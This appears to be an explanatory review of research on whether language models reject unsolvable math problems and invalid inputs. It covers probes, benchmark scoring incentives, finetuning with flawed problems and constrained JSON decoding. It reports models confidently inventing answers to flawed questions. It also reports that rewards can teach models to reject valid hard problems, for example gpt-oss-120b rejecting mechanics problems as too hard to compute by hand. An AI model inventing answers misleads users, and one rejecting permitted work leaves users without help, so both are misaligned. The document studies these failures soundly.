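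Even with this warning, the models rejected only 16.9% to 54.2% of the 284 flawed problems in the verified test set. Some of the other replies were unfinished, and a user would be less likely to mistake those for solutions than confident answers. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave an unsupported answer 27.8% of the time and ran out of tokens 55.3% of the time, often while repeating itself.

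For the external test, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed replies. At each stopping point, they asked the model for an immediate answer and, separately, for an explanation of why the problem was unanswerable. In more than half of the replies that had run out of tokens, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. The rate was lower for replies that had ended in an invented answer, but it rose with model size. In both groups, the model often gave a correct explanation.

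The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the request for one reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A model that can explain the flaw when asked may not have noticed it beforehand. Asking for an immediate answer avoids this problem, but a model halfway through a hard calculation may say "I don't know" only because it hasn't finished. Ruling this out requires knowing how often models say "I don't know" when interrupted in the same way on solvable problems.

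The test from inside used the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, using activations from throughout the models' reasoning. For each new problem, they averaged the probe's output over all the text so far and classified the problem as unsolvable if the average was above 0.5. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was above 80% by the end for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.

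Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaws internally but are too biased towards answering to act on this. Their figures make the size of the gap hard to judge, because probe accuracy counts both kinds of problem and the rejection rate counts only flawed ones. If the models never rejected a valid problem, the weakest model's rejection of 16.9% of flawed problems would amount to classifying about 58% of a balanced set correctly, well below the probes. The strongest model, Qwen3-14B, rejected 54.2%, which would amount to about 77% and leave only a small gap.

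A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of problems, but not what that information is. By the end of its reasoning, a model may have written several times that a value is missing, and the probe may be picking up on those sentences. The original problems also come from well-known competitions, so a probe could partly be separating familiar from unfamiliar wording. Wagner's classifier did well using only the text, which shows how easily such clues can inflate a result.

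A probe also does not show that the model uses the information. A researcher could test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe has learned and checking whether the model starts to reject solvable problems or answer unsolvable ones. Liu and colleagues instead used the probe to decide when to insert a written warning. This raised rejection rates, but a warning can change a reply whether or not the model was already using the information. "Err knowingly" is therefore a stronger claim than the probe can support. More direct evidence comes from the replies in which a model writes that a problem cannot be solved and then answers it.

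### Research-level problems in 2026

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark with 340 "Challenge" problems at graduate and research level and 99 "Refusal" problems that have no well-defined answer. The two sets are not matched pairs. The Refusal problems come from problems that mathematicians and students submitted and the organisers rejected because of contradictions, missing assumptions or multiple answers. They are more natural than SUM's problems, since their flaws are apparently mistakes by people trying to write good problems.

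To get credit for a flawed problem, a model had to identify the flaw, so a bare refusal did not count. Each model had three attempts at every problem, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Challenge problems solved, average | Flaws identified, average | Flaws identified at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
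| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.4% | 35.4% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.7% | 43.1% | 50.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% | 42.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7% | 27.6% | 35.4% |

Every model identified fewer than half of the flaws on average. GLM-5 identified the most, although it ranked ninth of eleven on the Challenge problems. The Challenge ranking is somewhat unfair to the open models, because many of those problems were added only after large open models, including gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve them.

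The last column shows how inconsistent the models were. GLM-5's two scores imply that it identified the flaw in some attempts and missed it in others on at least 36 of the 99 problems. A single correct rejection is therefore weak evidence that a model will reject the same problem next time.

More computation helped models solve problems but did not clearly help them reject flawed ones. Son and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a higher reasoning setting and then five times as many tokens. Across these changes, the number of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 63 to 101 of 340. The number of flaws it identified at least once fell from 60 to 52 of 99 with the higher setting, then rose to 55 with the extra tokens. The overall drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Qwen3-235B improved on both sets with more tokens, but the number of flaws it identified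 rose only from 5 to 9.

Model size also had an uneven effect. In the standard Qwen3 series, the share of flaws identified at least once fell from 11.1% in the smallest model to 5.1% at 8 billion parameters, then rose to 28.3% at 32 billion. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, which was trained differently, the share was 5.1%.

Son and colleagues do not report how often the models called a valid Challenge problem flawed. GLM-5 may be better at finding flaws, or it may just object more often. Requiring an explanation of the flaw only partly rules out the second possibility. It is also hard to guarantee that problems at this level are valid. When an outside organisation checked a sample of the full collection, it flagged about 5% of the problems for possible errors or ambiguity, which the organisers corrected or clarified.

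### When an assumption helps

One could object that these tests penalize models for being helpful. People often leave out details, and an assistant that asked how many days Nina works before estimating her weekly pay would soon become annoying. A sensible colleague would assume a five-day week.

This is a fair point about some of the misses, provided that the reply includes the assumption. "Nina earns $120 a day, so $600 if she works five days" gives the user a likely answer and an easy way to correct it. A bare "$600" omits the assumption, so a user whose Nina works three days would have no reason to question it. Software that extracts only the number discards the assumption even when the reply includes it.

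A stated assumption also has to be reasonable. DeepSeek-R1 included in its reply the assumption of a 25% discount on Kyle's book, but nothing in the problem supports that figure. With a 10% discount the original price would be $21.67, and with 50% it would be $39. Because GSM8K is public, the model may have been trained on the original problem and memorized the missing figure. GPT-4o gave a more useful reply by requesting the discount.

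The objection affects some studies more than others. Fan and colleagues had their judge read only the end of each reply, where it could miss an assumption stated earlier, so some replies they counted as failures may have been reasonable conditional answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model could state its assumption and still pass. Liu and colleagues told their models not to add assumptions, so a model that added one was disobeying the user. Son and colleagues fail a reply that answers as though the problem were sound, so one that points out the gap before answering could pass.

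The objection also holds only for underdetermined problems, where an added fact can complete the question without contradicting it. No added fact can make a nine-day week possible. To get an answer, the model has to change something the user wrote. The 9 could be a slip for 5 or 6, or "week" could be a mistake for a longer pay period, in which case $1,080 would be right. Only the user knows which part is wrong, and a reply with only a number gives them no sign that they need to check.

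## Training models to decline unsolvable problems

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a major reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply with invented details.

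This kind of scoring can rank the less reliable model higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's revision for *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

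### When a guess pays

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − k(1 − c)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when

c > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer if confidence exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
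|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. (The 2025 paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better to decline every question.

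This rule depends on the model doubting its answer, and an invalid input may not cause doubt. In Wagner's experiments, low confidence was a poor indicator of unsound questions. If a problem no longer gives the number of days Nina works, but a model is 95% confident that she earns $600 a week, it should answer under this rule even at a penalty of 9. The calculation also has to include the chance that the problem has no answer.

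### Adding the chance that the problem is invalid

Let q be the probability, on the model's estimate, that a problem is invalid, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if it is valid. Suppose that a correct rejection earns 1 point, like a correct answer, and that every error earns 0. Rejecting then earns q on average, while answering earns (1 − q)p. Rejecting pays when

q > (1 − q)p, or q > p / (1 + p)

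If the model would certainly solve a valid version (p = 1), it should reject only when the probability that the problem is invalid (q) is above one half. If it would solve a valid version half the time (p = 0.5), it should reject when q is above one third. If it would solve a valid version only one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the threshold falls to just under 5%. This reward can therefore teach a model to call problems invalid because they are hard, much as gpt-oss-120b rejected valid mechanics problems on the grounds that they were difficult to compute by hand.

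If every training problem is valid, a model that starts out rejecting a fifth of them earns 0 for each rejection, when an attempt would have earned p on average. Training therefore makes rejections rarer. Nothing counters this, because there are no flawed problems on which answering loses a point. The model ends up behaving as though q were close to zero, regardless of the problem's content.

These calculations show which behaviour earns more reward, but not what a network computes, and a model may not estimate q or p at all. A model that detects a flaw and answers anyway earns the same reward as one that never detects it, so this kind of training could make a model less likely to reject flawed problems without removing its ability to find the flaws.

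### Mixing unsolvable problems into training

Song and colleagues built SUM, a set of unsolvable problems, to test for this effect in reinforcement finetuning. In this kind of training, a model answers many problems, a program rewards each reply whose final answer matches the known solution, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded replies more likely. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, so declining was always an option.

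After ordinary finetuning on only solvable problems, models rarely rejected flawed ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rejection rate fell from 30% to 8% on the flawed problems in UMWP, a human-labelled set of unsolvable word problems. On the SUM test set, none of the four trained models rejected more than 2%.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unsolvable versions. They used the reward described above, which is 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary finetuning, then the result with the 10% mix.

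| Model | SUM, rejected | UMWP, rejected | SelfAware, rejected | GSM8K, solved | AMC 2023, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

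SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. The last two columns show accuracy on solvable math problems.

The three larger models learned to reject most flawed problems, and their accuracy on solvable ones usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The drops on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, are larger but less certain because the set has only 40 problems. The biggest drop amounts to four problems, although the figures average eight runs. The smallest model had that drop but rejected almost no flawed mathematics problems, so wrongly rejecting solvable problems is unlikely to be the cause. The drop may be due to chance or to training on fewer solvable problems.

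Training on a larger share of flawed problems made models reject more of them, but it also reduced some models' accuracy on solvable problems further. With a 30% share, even the smallest model rejected about 90% of flawed problems. With a 50% share, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but stayed roughly level for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

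The formula for q suggests that the share of flawed problems in training matters because it is the best estimate of q available to a model that cannot tell flawed problems from valid ones. At 10%, rejecting is better than answering only on problems the model would solve less than one time in nine. At 50%, rejecting is always at least as good as answering, so the model does best by rejecting everything until it learns to tell the two kinds apart.

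Researchers have found a similar drawback outside mathematics. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) examines "tool hallucination", in which a model invents software tools or misuses the ones it can call. It reports that prompting and further training both reduced the problem but consistently made the models less useful.

### Interrupting the model as it reasons

Liu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene during its reasoning. They use the probe described earlier, which estimates from the model's internal activations whether a problem is unsolvable. The software reads the probe at the end of each passage of reasoning, often where the model writes "wait". If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depends on something the question does not state.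 The software can also end the reasoning early.

The next table gives the results on SUM's verified test problems, without the intervention and then with it.

| Model | Flawed, rejected | Flawed, invented answer | Flawed, unfinished | Valid, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
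| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 25.0% → 15.9% | 38.0% → 9.9% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 17.9% → 9.5% | 27.8% → 12.3% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

After training, the rejection rate for unsolvable problems rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on valid problems fell by at most 2.5 points. But most of the new rejections replaced unfinished replies. Invented answers, which are more misleading, fell by between a quarter and a half. On UMWP, where the models already did better, the rejection rate rose by 7 to 30 points.

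The inserted instruction accounted for more of the improvement than the early stop. With the early stop alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rejected only 26.1% of flawed problems, and its invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Stopping the reasoning makes the model give a final answer, and without the instruction that answer was often a number.

The probe also has practical limits. It needs access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give to users of closed models. Liu and colleagues set a different threshold for each dataset, 0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP, and someone with a mixture of problems would not know which to use. They tried a version without the probe, which prompts the model for an immediate answer at each pause and inserts the instruction if the reply is "I don't know". On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this version had a 53.1% rejection rate, but accuracy on valid problems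 fell to 58.1%.

### Asking for the missing fact

"I don't know" is often a poor reply to a problem with a missing fact. In one problem, for example, Kyle paid $19.50 for a book after an unstated discount. The model could answer that the original price was $19.50 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the discount as a fraction. A user who knows the discount could then finish the calculation, and one who doesn't would know what to look up. The model could also help by asking for the discount. The reward in the SUM experiments gives no credit for either reply because it counts only the exact words "I don't know."

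Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward all three responses. During training, a GPT-based judge sorts each reply to a flawed problem into one of five classes, each with a fixed reward. The replies about Kyle's book in this table are invented examples of the classes.

| Class | Reply about Kyle's book | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | "What was the discount?" | 1.0 | 100 |
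| Conditions | "$19.50 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the discount" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "There is not enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 25% off, it was $26." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents silently | "$26" | −1.0 | 0 |

A conditional answer is hard to distinguish from a stated assumption. "If she works five days, Nina earns $600" and "Assuming she works five days, Nina earns $600" mean the same thing to a user, but a judge could put them in different classes. The rubric also ranks a reasonable stated assumption below a bare "There is not enough information", even though many users would find the assumption more helpful.

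Tong and colleagues used a language model to make the training problems. The model laid out each solution as a graph of steps, picked a condition that the answer depends on, removed or altered it, and rewrote the problem to read naturally. This produced 120,000 flawed problems, and about 30% of the questions used in training were flawed. They tested the trained models on 274 other problems made the same way and verified by human experts. The scores are averages on the 0–100 scale.

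| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the reinforcement training below | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Solvable problems only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Rewarded for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Training on solvable problems alone lowered the scores of both Qwen models, as in the SUM experiments. Both kinds of training with flawed problems raised the scores a great deal, but their results differed by only 2 to 8 points. A model that abstained on every flawed problem would score 50, so an average of 51.7 could come from a model that nearly always abstains, or from one that responds with a question about half the time and invents an answer the other half. Tong and colleagues report that abstention appeared early in training, while the two more useful responses slowly became more common.

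The comparison also favours the new method, because the same five classes determine both the training reward and the test score. When scored only on whether they declined, the Qwen3-8B models ranked in the opposite order. The model rewarded for "I don't know" scored 91.2% on SUM, while the model rewarded for all three responses scored 84.9%. Some of that gap may come from useful questions that the scoring did not count, and some from invented answers. Human labels agreed with the judge on 95–98% of the replies checked, but those replies came from GPT-5 and a much larger Qwen model, not from the models trained in the study.

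Accuracy on solvable problems fell relative to training on solvable problems alone. For the two Qwen models, GSM8K accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, less than the 5 to 6 points with the "I don't know" reward. For Llama, it fell by nearly 3 points, more than the 1 point with that reward.

Having three responses to choose from works well when a problem is missing information, because the rest of the problem is usually sound. The model can keep the part it has solved and mark what is missing. The choice helps less with a contradiction such as Nina's nine-day week, because a conditional formula would only hide the error, but the model can still ask which figure is wrong. Tong and colleagues score only the model's question and do not test what happens after the user replies.

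### Checking or recognizing edited problems

A model could do well in all of these experiments without checking whether a problem can be solved. Edited problems often have telltale wording, such as "some positive integers" where a competition problem would specify the set, or a final sentence that contains no question. A model that learned to reject such wording would catch many flaws in SUM and still solve the unedited problems in GSM8K.

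Researchers could test for this shortcut by having the same language model reword valid problems without breaking them, then counting how many the trained model rejects. A model that checks whether problems are solvable would solve these, while one that only recognizes edits would reject many of them. None of the three studies reports such a test. They do report accuracy on ordinary solvable problems, which limits how often the models can be rejecting problems they would otherwise have solved. But accuracy doesn't reveal how often they reject solvable problems they would have got wrong anyway, which is where the reward most favors rejection.

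The tests also give limited evidence that models learn to recognize unfamiliar kinds of flaw. The rise on UMWP suggests that training on SUM carries over to problems written by people, but these contain much the same kinds of flaw as SUM's, because Song and colleagues based their five kinds of edit on work by UMWP's creators. SelfAware differs more from the training problems, but the test used only its unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than doubled its rejection rate on SelfAware while rejecting only 1% of SUM's test problems, so a model can improve on the factual questions without learning to find flaws in mathematics.

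One comparison in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* suggests that what a model learns depends heavily on the flawed problems it is trained on. Tong and colleagues trained a model separately on equal amounts of data from three sources. The model scored 15.4 on their benchmark after training on problems in the style of TreeCut, a program that removes a needed link from a word problem. This was not far above the 8.7 it scored after training on solvable problems alone. It scored 47.4 with SUM problems and 51.7 with the paper's own problems, which had an advantage because the same process produced the benchmark. If practice on missing links had taught a general habit of checking for missing facts, the TreeCut score should have been much higher. TreeCut's flaws may be too uniform to teach much.

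The best evidence that models check the problem comes from the reasons they give for rejecting it. Liu and colleagues had another model compare each stated reason with a reference explanation. Their figures imply that 84% to 88% of rejections made with the intervention came with a correct reason. Odd wording alone would not usually reveal which fact was missing. But the intervention did not train these models, so it can only have drawn out an ability they already had. The SUM reward did not depend on the reason given. In its published reply to the blackboard problem, the SUM-trained model correctly rejected the problem but misstated how many answers would fit.

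A more demanding test would train a model on edited mathematics problems and then have it score pairs of chess positions, one legal and one illegal, that differ only in whose turn it is. The model could not detect the illegal positions from awkward wording, as it might with the edited problems.

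## Output formats that leave no room for rejection

A model can reject an input only if its output format allows it to. Many programs require replies in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and supply a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each must hold. If the schema for evaluating a chess position has only a whole-number field called "centipawns", the model cannot report that the position is invalid because Black has no king.

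If a developer only puts the schema in the prompt, the model can still object in prose. With constrained decoding, software enforces the schema while the model writes, so the model can't reply in prose. The method is popular because it guarantees output that a program can read. It can also speed up generation by 50%, according to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025).

### How constrained decoding works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software then picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes most of the procedure:

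1. Before the reply starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed.
2. After each token, it uses the grammar to work out which tokens can come next. A JSON reply can start with an opening brace, for example, but another brace in the middle of a field's name would break the rules.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
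4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks from those.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the last two steps as a formula. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

where Z is the total probability the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

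Suppose a model is scoring the position with no black king and the reply so far is `{"centipawns": `. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" | 0.40 | 0 |
| "There" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Invalid" | 0.10 | 0 |
| "1" | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| "3" | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| "0" | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The model gave a probability of 0.7 to words that begin an objection and 0.3 to digits. Z is therefore 0.3, and dividing by it gives the digits all the probability. The reply will contain a number, and nothing in it will show that an objection was more likely. The rescaled figures also overstate the model's confidence, because they give "1" a probability of 0.6 when the model gave it 0.18.

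In practice, the objection may be lost before the model writes it. A model that would otherwise write "Black has no king" must first write an opening brace and the field's name, and a number is a much more natural continuation of that text than an objection.

The developer can fix this by allowing a second form of reply:

`{"result": {"status": "scored", "centipawns": 150}}`

`{"result": {"status": "invalid", "reason": "Black has no king"}}`

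These are identical up to the value of "status", where the grammar allows either word. If the model gives 0.7 to "invalid" and 0.3 to "scored", masking leaves both unchanged and the objection gets through 70% of the time. (The outer "result" field is there because OpenAI's version does not allow a choice of forms at the top level.)

A simpler fix is to let "centipawns" be either an integer or null, JSON's marker for an empty value, but null doesn't show why the input was rejected. Separate status and reason fields would record the reason, but the schema would then accept a status of "invalid" alongside a score of 150. Using two separate forms prevents that combination.

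Field order also matters, because the model writes the fields in the order the schema lists them. In the two-form schema, it has to choose a status before it writes anything about the board. Adding a text field before "result" would let it list the pieces first, which may help a model that has not already reasoned about the position.

### What a schema can and cannot check

| Requirement | Can a schema enforce it? |
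|---|---|
| The score is a whole number | Yes |
| The score is between −10,000 and 10,000 | Yes |
| The reply includes a status | Yes |
| The status is either "scored" or "invalid" | Yes |
| Each side has one king | No |
| A beam can carry the stated load | No |

A schema describes the output and is normally the same for every input. It can cap a load at a fixed figure, but the load at which a beam collapses depends on its span, cross-section and material. A list of fields and types can't calculate that load.

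A program therefore needs its own semantic check. Running a rule checker before the model is cheapest, but a program can also check after it has parsed the reply and before it uses the number. With the two-form schema and the python-chess library, the code could look like this:

```python
result = json.loads(text)["result"]
board = chess.Board(fen)

if not board.is_valid():
    score = None
elif result["status"] == "scored":
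    score = result["centipawns"]
else:
    score = None
    flag_for_review(fen, result["reason"])
```

The first line only reads the reply. The board check uses the original position, not the model's assessment of it, so an illegal position gets no score even if the model supplied one. The last branch covers positions that the library accepts and the model rejects. Some of these will be false alarms, but others may have a fault the library does not check for, such as the bishop trapped behind its own pawn, so a person should review them.

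For an engineering problem, the code would also have to calculate the physical limit, such as the spinning disk's bursting speed.

As a simpler safeguard, many programs ask the model again whenever a reply fails to parse. Retrying can fix a missing bracket, but it doesn't catch a well-formed score for an impossible position, because that reply parses the first time. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, makes the same point about wrong answers in valid JSON.

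Retrying can undo correct rejections. Suppose a model rejects an invalid input in prose 70% of the time and returns a number 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The program treats every rejection as a parsing failure and tries again. After five attempts, the chance that it has accepted a number is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and after ten it is 97%. If the program retries until something parses, it always ends up with a number, as it would with masking.

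### What providers promise

OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs guarantees that replies will match the schema, except in cases such as a reply that reaches its length limit, but it does not guarantee that the values will be correct. The guide warns that a model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema, because the model will always try to fit the schema.

The service also returns a separate "refusal" field, which the guide describes only as a way to detect refusals on safety grounds. An empty refusal field is therefore not evidence that an input, such as a chess position, is valid.

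For inputs that cannot produce a valid response, OpenAI recommends adding instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model to return "empty parameters, or a specific sentence". The model can follow these instructions only if the schema allows such outputs, so the developer may have to change the schema as well as the prompt. If a field must hold an integer, it can't hold a sentence or be empty. The closest a model could come is 0, which in a chess evaluation means that the position is equal.

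*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's mode with similar ones from Google and Anthropic. All three use constrained decoding and support only part of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic's mode does not allow schemas that refer to themselves, and Google warns that its mode may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. A developer who adds an "invalid" form therefore needs to check that the provider accepts the new schema.

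### Effects on ordinary inputs

Most measurements of constrained decoding use valid inputs, so they show how enforcing a format changes answers, but not whether it makes a model miss more flaws in the input.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of replies matched the schema, depending on the model. With either of two constrained decoding tools, every reply matched. Accuracy mostly improved too, and for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters it rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with the better tool. Much of the improvement came from fixing simple format errors, such as prices written as text instead of numbers.

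Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model got full marks on the same task for an email whose entire body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." because the required field was present.

Ray found that small models calculated less accurately when he enforced a schema with room only for the answer than when he asked for JSON in the prompt. He tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, giving each 1,000 problems in several formats.

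| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Reply matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Reply matches the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program would have received about the same number of correct answers with or without enforcement, since many of the extra correct answers in the first column came in broken JSON. Enforcement changed the failures more. Without it, many failures caused a parsing error that a program could detect, but with it, nearly all were wrong answers in the right format.

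Ray also had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every reply matched the schema whether or not it was enforced, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, the model recorded a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes. Of the 104 errors under enforcement, 102 were in the duration alone, which suggests a problem with how the model filled that field rather than a general loss of ability.

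In a smaller test of four models, 40.7% of answers were correct when the models worked out the answer before putting it into the required format, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema. The same approach might help a model find flaws in invalid inputs, but the final format would still need a place to report them.

Results for larger models are mixed. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to extract data from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output. With the providers' structured modes, which are designed to guarantee valid output, 77 did. Most of the drop occurred because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés, which had accounted for 26 of the 107 valid outputs.

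Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. These scores count invalid output as zero, so some of the changes reflect output format rather than comprehension. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that adding enforcement for three models changed accuracy only slightly, by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

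Ferguson and colleagues suggest that enforcing an output format leaves a model no way to skip a field it cannot fill. This part of their argument is the most directly relevant to invalid inputs, but their experiment does not isolate this effect.

### With and without a way out

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this directly with questions that had no answer. In one set, 13 models read about a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, then had to describe how people had reacted without seeing the text of any reply.

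Each model answered the question in three formats: prose, a JSON schema that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in its fields, and a JSON schema that required a sentiment from a fixed list. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of replies that invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
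| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stricter schema requires a reply to name a sentiment, and every sentiment counts as invented, so a model can avoid a failure only by breaking the format. Haiku broke the format every time, and Opus did so in 39 of 53 replies. The 100% figures in the last column therefore show that models followed the schema, which makes them less surprising than they first appear.

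GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose, and never did so when the schema offered an alternative. The format must therefore have caused its failures in the last column, not an inability to detect that the replies were missing. For this model, Usman put the schema only in the prompt, so masking wasn't the cause either, and GPT-5.5 could have objected in prose, as Haiku did.

A second set used 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented a sentiment, such as "frustrated", every time the schema required one. But in the field for a customer quotation, which could hold any text, it wrote that no quotation was available. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so their caution about missing transcripts did not lead them to withhold answers on valid tickets.

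Usman then enforced the schemas on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All five invented a reaction every time, even when the grammar allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null. They used these values only 12 times in about 200 replies, always for how controversial the post was and never for the sentiment, themes or quotation. The models had also invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose replies, so the format was not their main problem. Allowing these values helps mainly models that would have objected in prose.

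All of these inputs lacked information, and most of the invented values were categories and text. A test closer to the chess example would give models illegal positions, enforce a schema with a numeric score, and compare how often they reject the positions with and without an "invalid" option. Including a matching legal position for each illegal one would show whether the option also leads models to reject legal positions. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

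### Questions with no correct option

Multiple choice is the simplest format of this kind. If none of the options is right, a model that must reply with a letter cannot answer correctly.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with two wrong options and told them to respond only with A or B. For example, one question asked for 0 + 0 and offered 1 and 4. To pass, a model had to point out that neither option was right or give the correct answer anyway. The researchers either warned the model that the answer might be missing, told it to choose regardless, or added nothing to the prompt. The table compares pass rates on simple addition with accuracy on ordinary versions of the questions.

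| Model | Warned | Nothing added | Told to choose | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
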